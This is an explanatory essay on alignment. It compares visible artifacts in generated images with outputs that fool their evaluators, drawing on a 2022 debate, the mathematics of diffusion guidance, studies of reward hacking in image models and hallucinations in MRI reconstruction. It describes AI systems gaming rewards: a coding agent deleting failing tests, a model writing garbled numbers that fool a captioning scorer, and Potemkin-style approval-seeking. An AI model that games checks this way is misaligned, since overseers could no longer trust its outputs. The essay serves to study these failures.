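# Visible Image Artifacts and Evaluator-Fooling Outputs: Which Failure of Optimization Matters for AI Alignment

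## The argument and where it comes from

A visible artifact is damage in a generated picture that an ordinary viewer notices, such as glaring colours or a hand with seven fingers. An evaluator-fooling output is one that passes inspection but fails its real aim, whether or not anything intended to deceive the inspector. For example, a computer program may look correct to the engineer who reviews it but return wrong answers in use. Both failures can appear when developers push an AI system hard toward a numerical score, but they matter in different ways to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Points from a 2022 debate among alignment writers can be combined into an argument that the main danger is outputs people wrongly judge to be good, and that ruined pictures reveal little about this danger because anyone can see they are ruined.

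### Generators, scorers and evaluators

A generative model learns from many examples what typical members of a class look like and then produces new ones. The website thispersondoesnotexist.com became known for showing portraits of people who never existed. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network, the generator, makes faces and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. What either kind of model learns about typical pictures acts as a generative prior, which keeps its output similar to the pictures it was trained on.

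A learned scorer is a model trained to give a numerical rating of how well an output meets some aim. A GAN's discriminator rates realism, and other learned scorers rate how well a picture fits a caption. A diffusion system can combine a prior, which supplies realism, with a scorer, which steers toward the user's prompt. The guidance weight sets how hard the system steers, and a weight of 1 means no extra steering.

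An evaluator is a person or model whose judgment determines whether an output is accepted or rewarded. An art director who picks one of four generated book covers is an evaluator, and so is a language model that grades another model's essays.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such verdicts in training. For a chatbot, developers show people pairs of replies and record which reply each person prefers. They train a scorer, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. They usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the chatbot's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. This penalty does roughly for text what the generative prior does for pictures.

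Reward hacking means raising the training score without achieving what the developers wanted the score to measure. For example, a coding agent rewarded when all tests pass can earn the reward by deleting the tests that fail.

### Score, verdict and quality

Reward hacking is a broad term, and it covers ruined portraits and persuasive wrong answers alike. Telling them apart takes three quantities. True quality, *q*, is how good an output actually is. The human verdict, *h*, is how good a person judges it to be. The training score, *s*, is what the training process rewards. If all three run from 0 to 1, the amount by which the score overstates the quality splits into two parts:

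*s* − *q* = (*s* − *h*) + (*h* − *q*)

In an invented example, a grotesque portrait that a faulty scorer rates highly might have *s* = 0.9, *h* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1, while a fluent, well-argued and false answer to a medical question might have *s* = 0.9, *h* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1. The score overstates the quality by 0.8 in both cases. The portrait is a visible artifact because the whole error lies between score and verdict, whereas the medical answer fools its evaluator because the error lies between verdict and quality.

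The split matters for RLHF because a reward model is meant to make *s* equal to *h*. A better reward model shrinks the gap between them, but it does not reduce *h* − *q*, which depends on the judges and on how much time, knowledge and help they have. The same output can therefore have different values of *h*. For example, a doctor with an hour to spare may reject a medical answer that a layman accepted in thirty seconds.

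For some tasks, people's judgment of an output can hardly differ from its actual quality. Whether a picture looks like a human face depends on how it looks to humans, so a large panel of viewers who all see a face cannot easily be wrong. Viewers can more easily misjudge other pictures. In the forum discussion *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, one commenter suggested that some generated landscapes were just as bad as the notorious generated hands, and that people are worse at noticing what is wrong with a landscape. Another participant answered that the imbalance was still real, because no human artist who could produce landscapes of that apparent standard would draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. The reply was that this argument still used "how good it looks to humans" as the measure, which was the point in dispute.

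### The exchange of 2022

The contrast between the two failures comes from an argument about faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) listed the gaps she saw in the usual reasoning for expecting catastrophe from superhuman AI. One step in that reasoning is that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had argued that leaving out a single component could spoil the whole. For example, a powerful system with every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever.

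Grace objected that this example describes what happens when someone sets a component to zero, and implies little about small errors, which seemed to her the relevant kind for a system that learns from a lot of data. She wrote that human faces could be called fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet face generators do not leave out the nose. Almost none of the portraits on thispersondoesnotexist.com were blatantly misshapen, although she said she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

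She used the letter *d* for the distance between the values developers intend a system to have and the values it ends up with, and treated the size of *d* as an open, quantitative question. More data makes *d* smaller. She thought it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as AI learns faces would carry them out better than she does. She made a large exception for the possibility that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the intended values. In that case, *d* could be almost anything.

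Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter in a few short lines, including "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that when asked for the most facelike thing possible, they produce something that is not very human. He called this one objection among many, and also raised the question of whether anyone can aim a system at a human concept at all.

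His argument depends on the difference between sampling and maximizing. A face generator samples pictures at random from a learned distribution, so it mostly produces typical faces. A maximizer searches for the single picture *x* with the highest score *s*(*x*). On a GAN, this search would mean freezing the discriminator and adjusting the picture until its rating stopped rising. The search soon reaches pictures unlike those the discriminator was trained on, where a high rating means little. Ege Erdil, a forecaster of AI developments and another participant in the debate, described the same problem in protein design. Researchers train a classifier to predict some property from a protein's structure, then search for the structure with the highest predicted value, but get garbage. Several people expected a maximally facelike picture to look horrifying, though at least one said he had not tried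 it.

One commenter disputed that reading of "maximally facelike", took the phrase to mean the most probable face under the generator, set the generator's random inputs to zero, and got a normal face. The reply was that the most typical case is not useful to a system pursuing a goal. The most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after correction for length, the same word repeated to the end of the page. Someone who wants a very good essay needs a scorer that still recognizes good essays when a search is optimizing hard for a high score, and building such a scorer is much harder than learning what ordinary essays look like.

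Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about AI, defended Grace's analogy by arguing that modern image generators do not maximize facelikeness. He said that a diffusion model's pictures become more realistic with a larger prior and more training data, and match the prompt better with a better scorer. In his view, bizarre pictures come from setting the scorer's weight too high, which he compared to creating a great AI and then deliberately crippling it. Another participant pointed out that Grace's own examples came from a GAN, and that anyone could optimize against its discriminator until the faces turned horrifying. Cannell replied that people usually don't do this unless they want a horrifying image.

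His opponents thought this protection had a drawback, because a generative prior keeps pictures realistic by sacrificing quality for typicality. This does little harm with faces, which are common in the training data. One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces, and then guided toward faces, would produce nightmares or nothing usable. He also argued that the best plans and futures may look strange by present standards, in which case a prior that favours the familiar would rule them out. Cannell thought a planning model could learn to handle unfamiliar situations by retraining on its own simulated futures.

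Cannell also applied the comparison to plans. A diffusion planner generates a sequence of actions and consequences the way an image model generates a picture. A prior supplies realistic sequences, and a scorer steers toward those with good outcomes. Cannell noted that increasing the scorer's weight produces plans that rate higher but are less realistic. A grotesque face therefore corresponds to a plan that cannot work, which he considered harmless. The dangerous failure corresponds to a system producing an ultra-realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy child. In that case, the prior is strong and the scorer is too weak to tell a good outcome from a bad one.

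It is an assumption that unrealistic plans are harmless. A plan may be impossible only in its last step, after the earlier steps have done damage. The picture of the corpse is not yet an evaluator-fooling output, because anyone who looks at it can see that it is the wrong picture. In the notation above, *h* is low and the error still lies between score and verdict. The error moves to the gap between verdict and quality when the evaluator has to judge a plan without being able to see how it will turn out.

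One of Cannell's critics proposed replacing the learned scorer with an army of perfect human labellers, which leaves only that second gap. The score is then the labellers' own verdict, so no visibly ruined output can win. But the labellers can still approve a state of the world that only looks good. If the real task is very hard, building a Potemkin village, a façade put up for the inspector, may be easier than doing the task. The critic expected strong enough optimization to produce such façades by default. Cannell asked why the system would be building Potemkin villages at all, and counted on tests inside closed simulations to prevent deception.

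Erdil made the same distinction in a recorded conversation about Grace's post with Ronny Fernandez, who had found her section on values the strongest part. Erdil said that a system that learns from human judgements learns to look good to humans, but is not guaranteed to be good. Fernandez said that people can judge almost flawlessly whether a drawing looks like a face. But if they have to make sure that a diamond is still in a room, many situations will look like success to every human observer even though the diamond is gone. For example, a photograph of the diamond could be placed in front of the security camera. Fernandez concluded that Grace's analogy had moved the difficulty from the complexity of human values to the problem of evaluating what an AI system does.

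Erdil agreed only in part, because he thought the stakes mattered as well. If a face generator fails once in a million tries, the failure does almost no harm, and its developers can learn from it and update the model. He added that face generators are good partly because developers have seen them fail many times and made corrections. If a system that makes major decisions in the world fails, there might be no second attempt.

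Erdil answered Cannell's case about diffusion planners by saying that a model which can predict how people act can also predict what people will approve. Training could then favour the actions that humans would think best over the actions that are best. Faces escape the problem, he argued, because a model of the human judge is far more complicated than the skill of drawing a face, so training would favour learning to draw. But for a hard problem, simulating the world could be more complicated than simulating the person who grades the answer. This was the crux of their disagreement. Cannell replied "Maybe?" and noted that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in models that learned the game Minecraft from human play and further reinforcement learning. He thought developers could keep retraining the scorer as the planner improved, so an argument that assumes a fixed scorer attacks a straw man.

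### The four premises

None of these people stated the argument to which they supplied the parts. Soares raised the inhuman face as a warning about powerful optimizers, and Erdil thought it a good warning. Cannell separated the grotesque picture from the dangerous one but expected better scorers to take care of the danger. The following is a reconstruction from several authors, and probably none of them would sign all of it:

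1. When strong guidance toward a learned scorer damages a picture, people see the damage.
2. Developers correct the failures that people see.
3. The dangerous failures are those that pass evaluation.
4. Training on human approval produces failures that pass evaluation.

If all four hold, the damaged pictures are a poor guide to the central danger. Developers will remove the visible damage for ordinary commercial reasons, and doing so won't be evidence that they have removed anything else.

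Experiments could test the claim that people see the damage, and the remark about landscapes is already a reason to doubt it. If viewers miss many errors in generated pictures, then pictures contain small, fairly harmless examples of evaluator-fooling. The contrast between the two failures would be less clear, but evaluator-fooling would be no less dangerous. The claim about correction relies on Erdil's low-stakes case, in which mistakes do little harm and developers can try again. It is weaker where a failure becomes obvious only after it has done harm. Visibility is also separate from harm, since an evaluator can miss a trivial error and an obvious failure can happen too fast for anyone to respond.

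In 2022 the claim about training on approval rested mostly on reasoning about what optimization would favour, so Cannell could fairly ask for an observed case. Researchers have since looked for one by training language models on human approval and counting how often people accept the models' wrong answers.

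## How strong guidance damages images, and why people notice

Cannell blamed bizarre pictures on giving the scorer too much weight. Anyone running a diffusion model can change that weight, and a little algebra shows why a high value leads to pictures unlike any in the training data.

### From noise to a picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to a real picture *x* and training a neural network to estimate the original from the noisy version *z*. They do this at every noise level, from faint grain to complete static. Under heavy noise, many originals are possible, so the best estimate is a blurred average of them. The network only has to restore fine detail when the noise is light.

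Sampling often takes around 50 steps. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the program moves the noisy image a small way toward that estimate.

For a perfectly trained network with estimate *D*(*z*), the difference (*D*(*z*) − *z*) divided by the variance of the noise equals the gradient of log *p*(*z*). This gradient points in the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable most quickly, so each step moves toward typical pictures. Guidance adds a second gradient to this one.

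### Guidance with and without a classifier

Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. They trained a separate classifier to estimate *p*(*c*|*z*), the probability that a noisy picture *z* belongs to a class *c*, such as a breed of dog. At each step the program works out which small change to the picture would most increase the classifier's confidence. It multiplies that change by the guidance weight *w* and adds it to the diffusion model's own direction:

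∇ log *p*(*z*) + *w* ∇ log *p*(*c*|*z*)

If *w* = 1, Bayes' rule makes this the correct direction for ordinary pictures of the class. A higher weight counts the classifier's evidence more than once. The intended result is a set of samples from the distribution proportional to

*p*(*x*) · *p*(*c*|*x*)ʷ

A weight of 3 has the same effect as three independent classifiers that all agree.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that this procedure resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone follows a classifier's gradient to find changes that confuse it. Common measures of image quality are also based on image classifiers, so a guided model might score well on them because its pictures confuse classifiers, whether or not they look better. *Generative Models* (2026) adds that a classifier may ignore most of a picture as long as it predicts the class correctly.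 For example, if a classifier recognizes a husky by its fur, its gradient will contain little information about how many legs the dog should have.

Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They trained a single network on pictures with class labels but left the label out of some training examples at random, so the network could estimate the clean picture both with the condition, *D*(*z*, *c*), and without it, *D*(*z*). The same method works with captions. At each step, the program makes both estimates, subtracts one from the other to find what the condition contributes, and exaggerates that contribution:

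*D*(*z*) + *w* [*D*(*z*, *c*) − *D*(*z*)]

A weight of 0 ignores the caption, and a weight of 1 gives the network's ordinary estimate for it. A weight of 7.5 goes 7.5 times as far from the uncaptioned estimate. (Ho and Salimans start their own scale one lower, so their 0 is 1 here.)

This method still has an implied classifier. By Bayes' rule, *p*(*c*|*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*), the ratio of how probable the picture is with the caption to how probable it is without one. The bracketed difference corresponds to the slope of that ratio's logarithm, so the favoured distribution is the same as before. The ratio acts as the learned scorer, although nobody trained one. Ho and Salimans warned that two imperfect estimates can combine into a bad classifier. Also, the difference between two neural network outputs is not in general the gradient of any classifier.

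Moderate guidance helps a great deal. Researchers often measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower values being better. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a guidance weight of 1.5 reduced the FID of one model, DiT-XL/2, from 9.62 to 2.27. A toy example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) suggests one reason a weight of 1 may not be best. Sampling starts from generic noise, which differs slightly from fully noised pictures of the requested class, so some extra guidance may help. Too much may move samples into regions where real data are rare.

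### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a picture is a single number *x*, such as the redness of the sky. Pictures in general follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pictures captioned "sunset" follow N(1,1), so they are somewhat redder on average. The implied classifier's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

log [*p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*)] = −(*x* − 1)²/2 + *x*²/2 = *x* − ½

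The score rises by 1 for every unit of redness and never levels off. Multiplying the general density by *w* copies of this evidence gives

exp(−*x*²/2) · exp(*w*(*x* − ½)) ∝ exp(−(*x* − *w*)²/2)

which is N(*w*,1). At *w* = 1 this is the true distribution of sunsets. At *w* = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the samples centre on 7.5, which is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean for real sunsets. Only about one real sunset in 25 billion would be so red. Meanwhile, the implied score at the centre of the samples has risen from 0.5 to 7.

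The prior is still at work here. The term −*x*²/2 pulls samples back toward 0, and without it *x* would grow forever. But the two forces balance at *x* = *w*, so raising the weight moves the balance point as far from real sunsets as the user likes. (A KL penalty in RLHF sets up a similar balance.)

The example exaggerates by giving the score no ceiling. A real probability cannot exceed 1, so a perfect classifier's score would level off once the picture was plainly a sunset. The score here keeps rising because the two distributions are inconsistent: N(0,1) cannot be the exact distribution of all pictures if a fixed share of them follow N(1,1). Imperfect models of the two distributions can be inconsistent in the same way. If the distributions are consistent, the favoured distribution may hardly move. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, considered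 two equally common clusters that lie far apart. At any weight of 1 or more, the favoured distribution for one cluster was almost the same as the real one.

Yet neither of the two standard samplers they tested produced that distribution. Real samplers generally don't draw from *p*(*x*) · *p*(*c*|*x*)ʷ. Each step combines noisy versions of the two distributions, which gives a different result from combining the clean distributions and then adding noise. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) studied this mismatch for simple mixtures in *What does guidance do?* and proved that when each component has a limited range, higher weights gather samples at the edge of the real conditional range, away from its most typical points.

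*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a richer case, in which the captioned pictures are modelled as several clusters and the uncaptioned ones as a single broad Gaussian. With only one cluster, its theorem gives exactly N(*w*,1) for the sunset example. With several, guidance magnifies whatever distinguishes each cluster from the general average. It also draws samples toward one central picture, the one the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero.

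They looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and image models they had trained themselves. Higher weights pushed samples along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. They also chose prompts that gave two kinds of picture about equally often at a weight of 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As the weight rose, the kind predicted by the theory became more common, but the other did not vanish. The exact favoured distribution is therefore wrong for real images, but exaggeration does occur. The loss of variety is harder to notice, because someone who sees only one picture cannot tell that the alternatives have become rare.

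### Oversaturation and its remedies

At high weights, colours become glaring, compositions become simpler and unrealistic details appear. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced the glaring colours to one part of the guidance update. They rewrote the guided estimate as

*D*(*z*, *c*) + (*w* − 1) Δ, where Δ = *D*(*z*, *c*) − *D*(*z*)

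A picture is a long list of pixel values, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Sadat and colleagues split Δ into a part parallel to the captioned estimate and a part at right angles to it. If the parallel part points the same way as the estimate, adding it multiplies every value in the picture by

1 + (*w* − 1) *r*

where *r* is the length of the parallel part divided by the length of the estimate. With an invented *r* of 0.05, the factor is 1.33 at a weight of 7.5 and 1.7 at a weight of 15, and something like it applies at every step. The values soon reach the ends of their range, much as they do when someone turns the contrast up too far.

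When Sadat and colleagues applied only the parallel part, the pictures became more saturated but hardly any better than unguided ones. The perpendicular part improved the pictures without oversaturating them. Their method, adaptive projected guidance, shrinks the parallel part to nearly nothing. It also limits the length of each update and subtracts some of what earlier updates added.

They measured saturation by converting each picture to hue, saturation and value and averaging the saturation channel. For DiT-XL/2 at a weight of 4, their method reduced saturation from 0.37 to 0.30 and FID from 19.14 to 9.34. For Stable Diffusion XL at a weight of 15, saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but FID fell only from 26.29 to 25.35. So removing most of the excess colour still left differences between those pictures and real ones.

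In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) examined whether oversaturation comes from a picture's low frequencies, the broad areas of colour and light that remain after fine detail is filtered out. They first set the high-frequency part of the signal to zero throughout sampling, and the pictures were still oversaturated. They then divided the low-frequency part into regions that changed little from one step to the next and regions that changed a lot. Zeroing the steady regions reduced the oversaturation, while doing the same to the changing regions did not prevent it and sometimes ruined the picture.

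Song and Lai suggest accumulation as a possible root cause of this. Suppose a pixel starts at a brightness of 0.5 and each step adds 0.1. The changes all have the same sign, so they add up, and a high weight multiplies the total until the pixel turns white. In a region where one step adds 0.3 and the next subtracts 0.2, much of the change cancels. Accumulation fits well with the earlier explanation, since a gain applied at every step also keeps pushing in the same direction. Their remedy roughly halves the low-frequency signal in the steadier regions before guidance amplifies it.

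Their results for Stable Diffusion XL are below. The CLIP score is a learned model's rating of how well a picture fits its caption. Their FID values differ greatly from those of Sadat and colleagues because the test conditions differ, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

| Method | Weight | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
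| Ordinary guidance | 5 | 91.35 | 17.13 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary guidance | 10 | 96.35 | 17.11 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary guidance | 15 | 112.68 | 17.38 | 0.39 |
| Adaptive projected guidance | 15 | 105.83 | 17.28 | 0.36 |
| Song and Lai's method | 15 | 94.20 | 17.16 | 0.37 |

Raising the weight of ordinary guidance from 5 to 15 improved the caption score but moved the pictures further from real ones, as the sunset example would suggest. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, the caption score fell slightly over the same range, from 16.75 to 16.63. The caption score comes from CLIP, which is a separate model from the implied classifier whose score guidance raises, so the two scores need not rise together.

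This work supports the premise that developers correct the failures people see. Dynamic thresholding, an earlier remedy, limited extreme pixel values, but Sadat and colleagues note that it tended to produce images that lacked detail. Later methods have kept more of guidance's benefits. Nobody had to discover the problem before developing these methods, because it was already obvious from the colours.

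### Reward hacking in image models

Guidance leaves the trained network unchanged, so a user who dislikes a garish picture can lower the guidance weight and try again. Reinforcement learning changes the network's generative prior, making high-scoring pictures more probable in all later sampling.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of training to Stable Diffusion with a method called DDPO. The method treats each denoising step as an action, scores only the finished picture, and adjusts the network so that steps leading to high scores become more likely. One of the scores was the size of the compressed image file. Training for large files eventually removed all recognizable content and left high-frequency noise, which is hard to compress. This failure didn't come from an error in a learned scorer, because the file sizes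 were accurate but a bad measure of picture quality.

Another of their scorers used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each picture in words, and a second program compared the description with the prompt. This improved pictures of animals doing unusual things, such as riding bicycles. But when the prompts asked for a particular number of animals, the image model began writing the number into the picture. One example has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The garbled text led LLaVA to describe six turtles, so the picture scored well with the wrong number of animals. Researchers had already named this weakness in image-reading models a typographic attack. Here the attack emerged without anyone designing it, because garbled lettering earned a higher score.

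Black and colleagues said that no general-purpose method existed for preventing such failures. For their sample pictures, they picked by hand the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. This worked because people could see the deterioration. They couldn't rely on the score to detect it, since the score could keep rising as the pictures got worse.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, made a more systematic study. They trained Janus-Pro, an image model available with 1 billion or 7 billion parameters, on three learned scorers:

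- HPS, which predicts which pictures people prefer.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present.
- ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt.

They trained separate models on each of these, and another on HPS and Grounding DINO together, for about 3,000 steps. Improving one kind of measure often worsened another. HPS training raised preference and aesthetic scores but made objects and their positions less accurate. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the smaller model's HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterward.

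The HPS-trained models made vivid, oversaturated pictures, much like the results of excessive guidance. Training with every scorer also led to structural damage, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body joined to a bear's head. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong and the structural artifacts remained. A second scorer can help only with flaws that it detects and the first one misses, and neither HPS nor Grounding DINO reliably detected flaws such as bent rackets.

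Hong and colleagues tested this directly with 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but one had artifacts and the other, by human judgement, did not. A scorer earned one point for ranking the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. HPS reached 0.53, ORM 0.56 and Grounding DINO 0.58, though the last two each gave tied scores to about 70% of the pairs. A widely used aesthetic scorer reached 0.42 because it ranked the damaged picture higher more often than the clean one. The best existing scorer, ImageReward, reached 0.68.

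They then built an artifact penalty called ArtifactReward. Using about 200 example images, they refined the wording of a question that asks an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unintended artifacts. The probability the model gives to "no" serves as an extra score during training. On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward had an accuracy of 0.80, ranking the damaged picture higher in 39 of them.

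Adding the penalty to HPS training raised the smaller model's realism grade from 0.45 to 0.58. In the larger model, HPS training alone had lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and the penalty raised it to 0.66. Aesthetic grades usually fell with the penalty, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

These grades are weaker evidence because they came from GPT-4o rather than people. Hong and colleagues had shown that automatic scorers often miss these artifacts. GPT-4o also gave the smaller model a higher realism grade after ordinary HPS training (0.45) than before it (0.36), although that training had produced visible distortions. Either HPS training improved many pictures while damaging others, or GPT-4o overlooked some of the damage. A human panel could have shown which explanation was right.

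*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. The paper compares four scorers by how often each predicted human preferences between pictures. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%.

They then trained an image model to raise only its CLIP score. After 100 steps, almost nothing had changed. After 400, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. HP was the best of the four at predicting what people prefer, so its fall suggests that people would have liked the pictures less.

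Ba and colleagues found that using one target score for every prompt is another cause. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others. If the target is higher than any good picture for a prompt can score, training may push the model to reach it some other way. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt, using the best combinations of scores among pictures the model has already made. It also removes weak scorers when they begin to cause damage. In human comparisons, its pictures won nearly 80% of the time.

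### Why people notice

People will misjudge the pictures that a scorer overrates only if they miss the same flaws, and they mostly notice malformed objects. In the 202 pairs, people identified damage that several scorers could hardly detect. Training increased *s* − *h*, the gap between the score and the human verdict. It had no particular tendency to increase *h* − *q*, the gap between the verdict and the picture's quality, because no step in the training depended on whether a person would be fooled.

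People are also unusually good at judging these images. They have spent their lives looking at hands, faces and animals, and most can recognize a wrong hand without being able to say what the correct proportions are. They can see from the image alone that a man has a bear's head, without looking up a fact or waiting for consequences. A developer can glance through hundreds of samples in the time it takes to check one long program, so it is practical to repeat the inspection throughout training.

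Guidance at a weight of 7.5 or 15 pushes samples far in whatever direction distinguishes the captioned pictures. Viewers will see the excess if it is in colour or shape, but they may miss it if it is in something they can't judge by eye, because a picture can look entirely natural and still be wrong about the world.

Even for colour, human and automatic judgements are not fully independent. HPS was trained on human choices, and people like vivid pictures up to a point. A scorer can learn that preference without learning its limit. Its scores and people's ratings rise together at first, and diverge only when the colours become garish. Sadat and colleagues note that users kept choosing high guidance weights despite the side effects, because the pictures were better than the alternatives.

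Some damage takes more than a glance to notice. Anyone can see that "sixx ttutttas" is nonsense, but people have to count the turtles to notice that there are eight. Ba and colleagues found that pictures from the early stages of reward hacking differed only slightly from normal ones. By the time the signs were obvious, the training run was hard to recover. They therefore collected examples of mild damage for each scorer and gave a vision-language model a summary of what to look for. When that model detected the early signs, the system dropped the scorer responsible and returned to an earlier version of the image model.

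## Errors in generated images that viewers miss

A viewer can reject a hand with seven fingers from the picture alone. But some images, such as brain scans, are supposed to be accurate records of a particular subject, and a radiologist can't tell from a normal-looking scan alone whether the patient's brain really looks like that. Researchers now use generative models to produce medical images from incomplete data, and the errors can look like ordinary anatomy.

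This tests the belief that people will see when a generated image is wrong, which underlies the premise about strong guidance toward a learned scorer. It doesn't test that premise directly, because a reconstruction system steers toward real measurements and can go wrong even when the guidance weight is not too high.

### Reconstructing a scan from part of the data

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes, and a computer combines them into an image. Each measurement takes time, and sick infants can't lie still for long, so an accelerated scan leaves some measurements out. At an acceleration of 2, the scanner collects half of them.

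Arefeen, Levac and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI*, used a diffusion model to fill the gap. They write the measurements as *y* = *Ax* + noise, where *x* is the true image and *A* stands for what the scanner does, including the frequencies it skips. The method works like classifier guidance, with the measurements in place of the class label. At each step, the program follows

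∇ log *p*(*z*) + ∇ log *p*(*y*|*z*)

The first term comes from a diffusion model trained on earlier scans and pulls the noisy image *z* toward typical brains. To compute the second term, the program takes the model's current estimate of the clean image and calculates what the scanner would have measured if that estimate were right. It then changes the image slightly to reduce the squared difference from the real measurements. After 450 steps, the image looks like a brain and roughly matches the scanner's measurements.

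The result is approximately a sample from the posterior, the probability distribution over images that are consistent with the measurements. There may be many such images. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 4. The images (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3) all fit perfectly. If healthy tissue has equal pixels and a lesion brightens the left one, a model trained mostly on healthy brains will usually produce (2, 2), even for a patient whose true image is (3, 1).

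If a detail *d* satisfies *Ad* = 0, then *A*(*x* + *d*) = *Ax*, so adding or removing the detail leaves the measurements unchanged. Stronger guidance can't correct such an error because there is no mismatch to reduce. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) examines whether such details could matter in brain MRI. It adds realistic details to brain scans while barely changing the accelerated measurements. A reconstruction network then produces nearly the same image with or without the detail. If the altered scan had been a real patient's, the detail would have been missing from the reconstruction.

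### What expert readers found

Arefeen and colleagues used a small scanner inside a neonatal intensive care unit. They took complete scans of infants' brains and discarded about a third of the data, so they had both a full image of each brain and a reconstruction from the rest. Two paediatric neuroradiologists, with 18 and 20 years of experience, then judged the results in two ways.

In the blind test, the readers rated 18 full scans and the 18 matching reconstructions in random order. On a scale from 1 to 3, the full scans averaged 2.4 for overall quality and the reconstructions 2.2. The readers never rated a reconstruction as non-diagnostic for any of the five brain structures on the form. But the form had no question about invented structures, and a reader who saw only the reconstruction would have had little basis for answering one.

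In the other test, readers compared 36 pairs of images side by side, knowing which was the full scan, and judged whether the reconstruction contained anything that the full scan did not. Of the 72 scores, 83.3% indicated no added structure, 12.5% slight additions and 2.8% many additions. The remaining 1.4% indicated that slight detail was missing. Some of the additions may have been real anatomy that noise had hidden in the full scan, but readers could question them only because they had the full scan for comparison.

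These are modest error rates at a modest acceleration, and Arefeen and colleagues considered the images adequate for clinical use. In another reader study, *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), a neuroradiologist reviewed 80 patients without knowing which images were which, and rated reconstructions from half the data above the standard images for sharpness, artifacts and overall quality. A second reader, who saw 21 patients, found little difference. These ratings show that the images looked good, but not that each structure in them was real.

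A better test is whether doctors still reach the right diagnosis. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight readers looked for significant cancers in 120 cases. At an acceleration of 3, they thought the AI reconstructions looked better than the complete scans, although the reconstructions used a third of the data. At an acceleration of 6, when scans took about 30 to 90 seconds, cancer detection trended downward, but the loss wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). So scans can collect much less data without much harm to this diagnostic task. This doesn't show that a rare finding the readers weren't looking for would be preserved equally well.

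In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN to restore CT scans after reducing their resolution by a factor of four. In one restored image, a single continuous loop of bowel had become two loops, and a plaque-like structure had appeared elsewhere. Both errors looked like anatomy and became evident only in a careful comparison with the original scan.

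To search for such errors automatically, Kc and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches and compared each patch with the same part of the original, one range of spatial frequencies at a time. They flagged a patch if the two stopped matching at too coarse a level of detail, using a threshold set from errors that people had marked by hand. The method flagged 3.7% of patches in 188 images of the kind the GAN had learned from, and 6.5% in sharper images, which the GAN had not seen in training. These are not general rates of hallucination, because all the test images came from one patient and the method missed some visible discrepancies. But errors were more common on the unfamiliar data, where a prior is most likely to be wrong.

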